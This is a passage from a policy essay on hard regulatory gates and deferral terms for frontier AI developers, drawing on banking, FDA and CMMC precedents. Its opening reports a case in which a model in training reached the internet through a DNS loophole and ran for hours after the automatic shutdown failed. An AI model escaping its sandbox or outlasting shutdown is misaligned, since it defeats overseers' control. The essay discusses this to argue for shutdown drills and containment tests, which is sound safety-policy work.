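The ability to stop a run has to work in practice, so a gate should require a successful shutdown drill. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) describes how a model in training reached the internet through a loophole in DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

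OpenAI now has a central system for halting a model's output. Its paper *Control Room* reports that the system can do so within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system itself goes down. The second feature seems particularly useful because the model would not keep running without a working shutdown system. An outside tester could check both features in an afternoon.

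Live detection uses a lot of computing power, so smaller developers might object to making it a gate. The gate should therefore cover only agents that have tools and could do serious damage with them. A university testing a weak model without internet access doesn't need the same detection system.

A working process for reporting incidents cannot be deferred, but a standard format can come later. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common incident-reporting protocols. Developers would probably argue about what counts as an incident, since a broad definition would require them to report many harmless failures. A regulator could first require reports of actions outside a test environment and add less serious cases later.

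Whether external review can wait is a close call. It shows whether the other safeguards work, which is a good reason to require it before release, as safety advocates would want. It also matters more when a company's own checks are weak, and Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they studied a score of zero for involving internal auditors. The main argument for letting it wait is that there may not be enough qualified reviewers.

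More reviewers are now getting access. OpenAI now lets outside assessors work inside the company and has published protocols for them on conflicts of interest and disputes. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal from November 2026, would go further by placing federal examiners inside companies to test safeguards during model development. Once there are enough reviewers, there will be little reason to defer external review.

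Journalists and researchers would object to letting developers publish full reports after release, because a developer can use the delay to avoid awkward questions. Publishing a short summary before release addresses much of this objection, so release should be conditional on it.

### Terms for a safe deferral

A developer should start work on a requirement before deferring it, as the FDA can now require of drug companies. If it defers an outside review, it should give the reviewers access before it starts using the model, because it will have less reason to hurry once it has customers.

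The permission should expire automatically on a fixed date, because regulators with discretion often prefer to negotiate. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that US bank regulators shared a philosophy of working informally with banks. In about half of the 72 cases it sampled, the regulators' efforts neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the problem. An outsider could grant one extension if the delay is clearly someone else's fault, such as a supplier's.

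Someone outside the company should also test the repaired control and confirm that the gap is closed. Otherwise the public has to take the company's word for it, as with Anthropic's postponed security goal. If outside assessors are scarce, they could check every repair to a serious gap and a random sample of the rest.

A developer should have a cap on how many requirements it can defer at once, and it should never defer two protections against the same harm. Suppose two safeguards each stop 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently. If both are in place, 1 per cent of attacks succeed. If the developer defers one, 10 per cent succeed, and if it defers both, all of them do. A limit on the number of items alone, like CMMC's 22, would not stop a developer from deferring both. AI developers also lack the failure data that nuclear plants use to recalculate their risk when another part breaks.

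Economic theory suggests one more term, a limit on how widely the developer can use the model while the deferral is open. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a firm that can expand a risky technology but can't shrink it. The firm learns about the dangers as it expands and as time passes. It may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from harm than the rest of society.

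Under those assumptions, an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. The regulator caps how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The firm can still go more slowly if it sees a danger that the regulator has missed. Among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This is useful because many organisations abandon strict rules after adopting them.

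A speed limit works only if the regulator can see how widely the developer uses the model, which is difficult when all the use is internal. The limit also shouldn't be so tight that nobody learns anything, because, as Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out, approval with conditions that prevent learning is much like refusing approval. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator choose between immediate release and sandbox testing, then use what it learns to decide whether to release or withdraw the model.

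Suppose a developer has passed all the gates but its outside review is unfinished. It could let 200 employees use the model for 60 days, with close monitoring and the safeguards for the worst plausible result. The reviewers would have access from the first day. On day 60 the model would go offline unless they had finished and found the safeguards adequate. These numbers are examples, and a more dangerous model should have tighter limits.

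### Objections to hard gates

Gates give organisations a reason to argue that the rule doesn't apply to them, as some federal agencies did with the high-impact label. Anthropic saw the same problem in its old policy. GovAI explains that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

The best reply is to apply the stricter rule to any model that might be over the threshold until tests show otherwise, and to have an outsider check the label. This won't stop a company that hides a model altogether. But allowing deferrals wouldn't remove the incentive to relabel models either, since a developer can also avoid a remediation plan that way.

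Governments and companies also tend to weaken gates that become burdensome. The Department of Defense abandoned the first CMMC, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Thrift regulators cut the capital requirement from about 5 per cent of assets to 3 per cent just as many firms were failing to meet it. Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell such changes from sensible revisions when a company doesn't publish a record of its changes.

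The first version of CMMC did not let contractors defer any controls, even some that matter very little, and that probably made it harder to defend. This is a good argument for keeping the list of AI safety requirements that cannot be deferred short. A short list of requirements that are cheap to meet or clearly vital should last longer, especially if it is in law and the government has to give notice before weakening it.

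The complaint that gates penalise careful developers is strongest when each company sets its own. A developer that stops alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards instead. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold in a series. OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass, so it's unclear how strict the standards would be.

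US law wouldn't bind every foreign rival, so gates that delay American developers could shrink their lead over Chinese ones. Amodei puts that lead at a year or less in most cases. A gate that takes a few weeks to meet would use up little of it, but one that takes two years could use up all of it. Most of the gates proposed here, such as logging, a working shutdown system and an isolated test environment, should take weeks. Securing model weights is the main exception, though it also stops rivals from closing the gap by stealing them.

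Finally, a gate could freeze standards that are still immature. *First, Do No Harm* (2023) argues that technology moves much faster than government policy, and that a new approval agency would need time to hire staff and set up procedures. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compares prior authorisation with liability and later withdrawal, and concludes that authorisation should be lenient whenever a regulator uses it. That advice is sensible when a regulator can withdraw the product after bad news, but not for a stolen or published model.

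Banking offers some support for the worry about frozen standards. After the thrift crisis, Congress passed a law that, according to Economic Commentary (1992), forced regulators to intervene earlier and more vigorously in troubled banks. The law tied mandatory steps to a bank's capital, which often falls only after its loans have gone bad. GAO pointed out this weakness in 2007. More than 300 institutions then failed in the financial crisis, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). American Banker's *GAO* reports that the mandatory steps did little to reduce losses at the banks that failed.

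An AI gate that depended on reported misuse or past incidents would have the same flaw. Capability tests and shutdown drills are better triggers because they can reveal a problem before it causes harm, though the tests are still imperfect.

Strict outside checks don't have to hold an industry back. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that documentation and third-party validation helped aviation software develop by reducing uncertainty about who would be liable. Aviation had decades to work out its standards, but AI developers may not have that long. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends setting safeguards now and strengthening them with experience.

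A gate can allow for this if it specifies the result and leaves the method open. For example, a rule might require that a tester try and fail to escape from the test environment, without naming the containment software. The regulator could review each gate every year and keep the old version in force until a replacement is ready.
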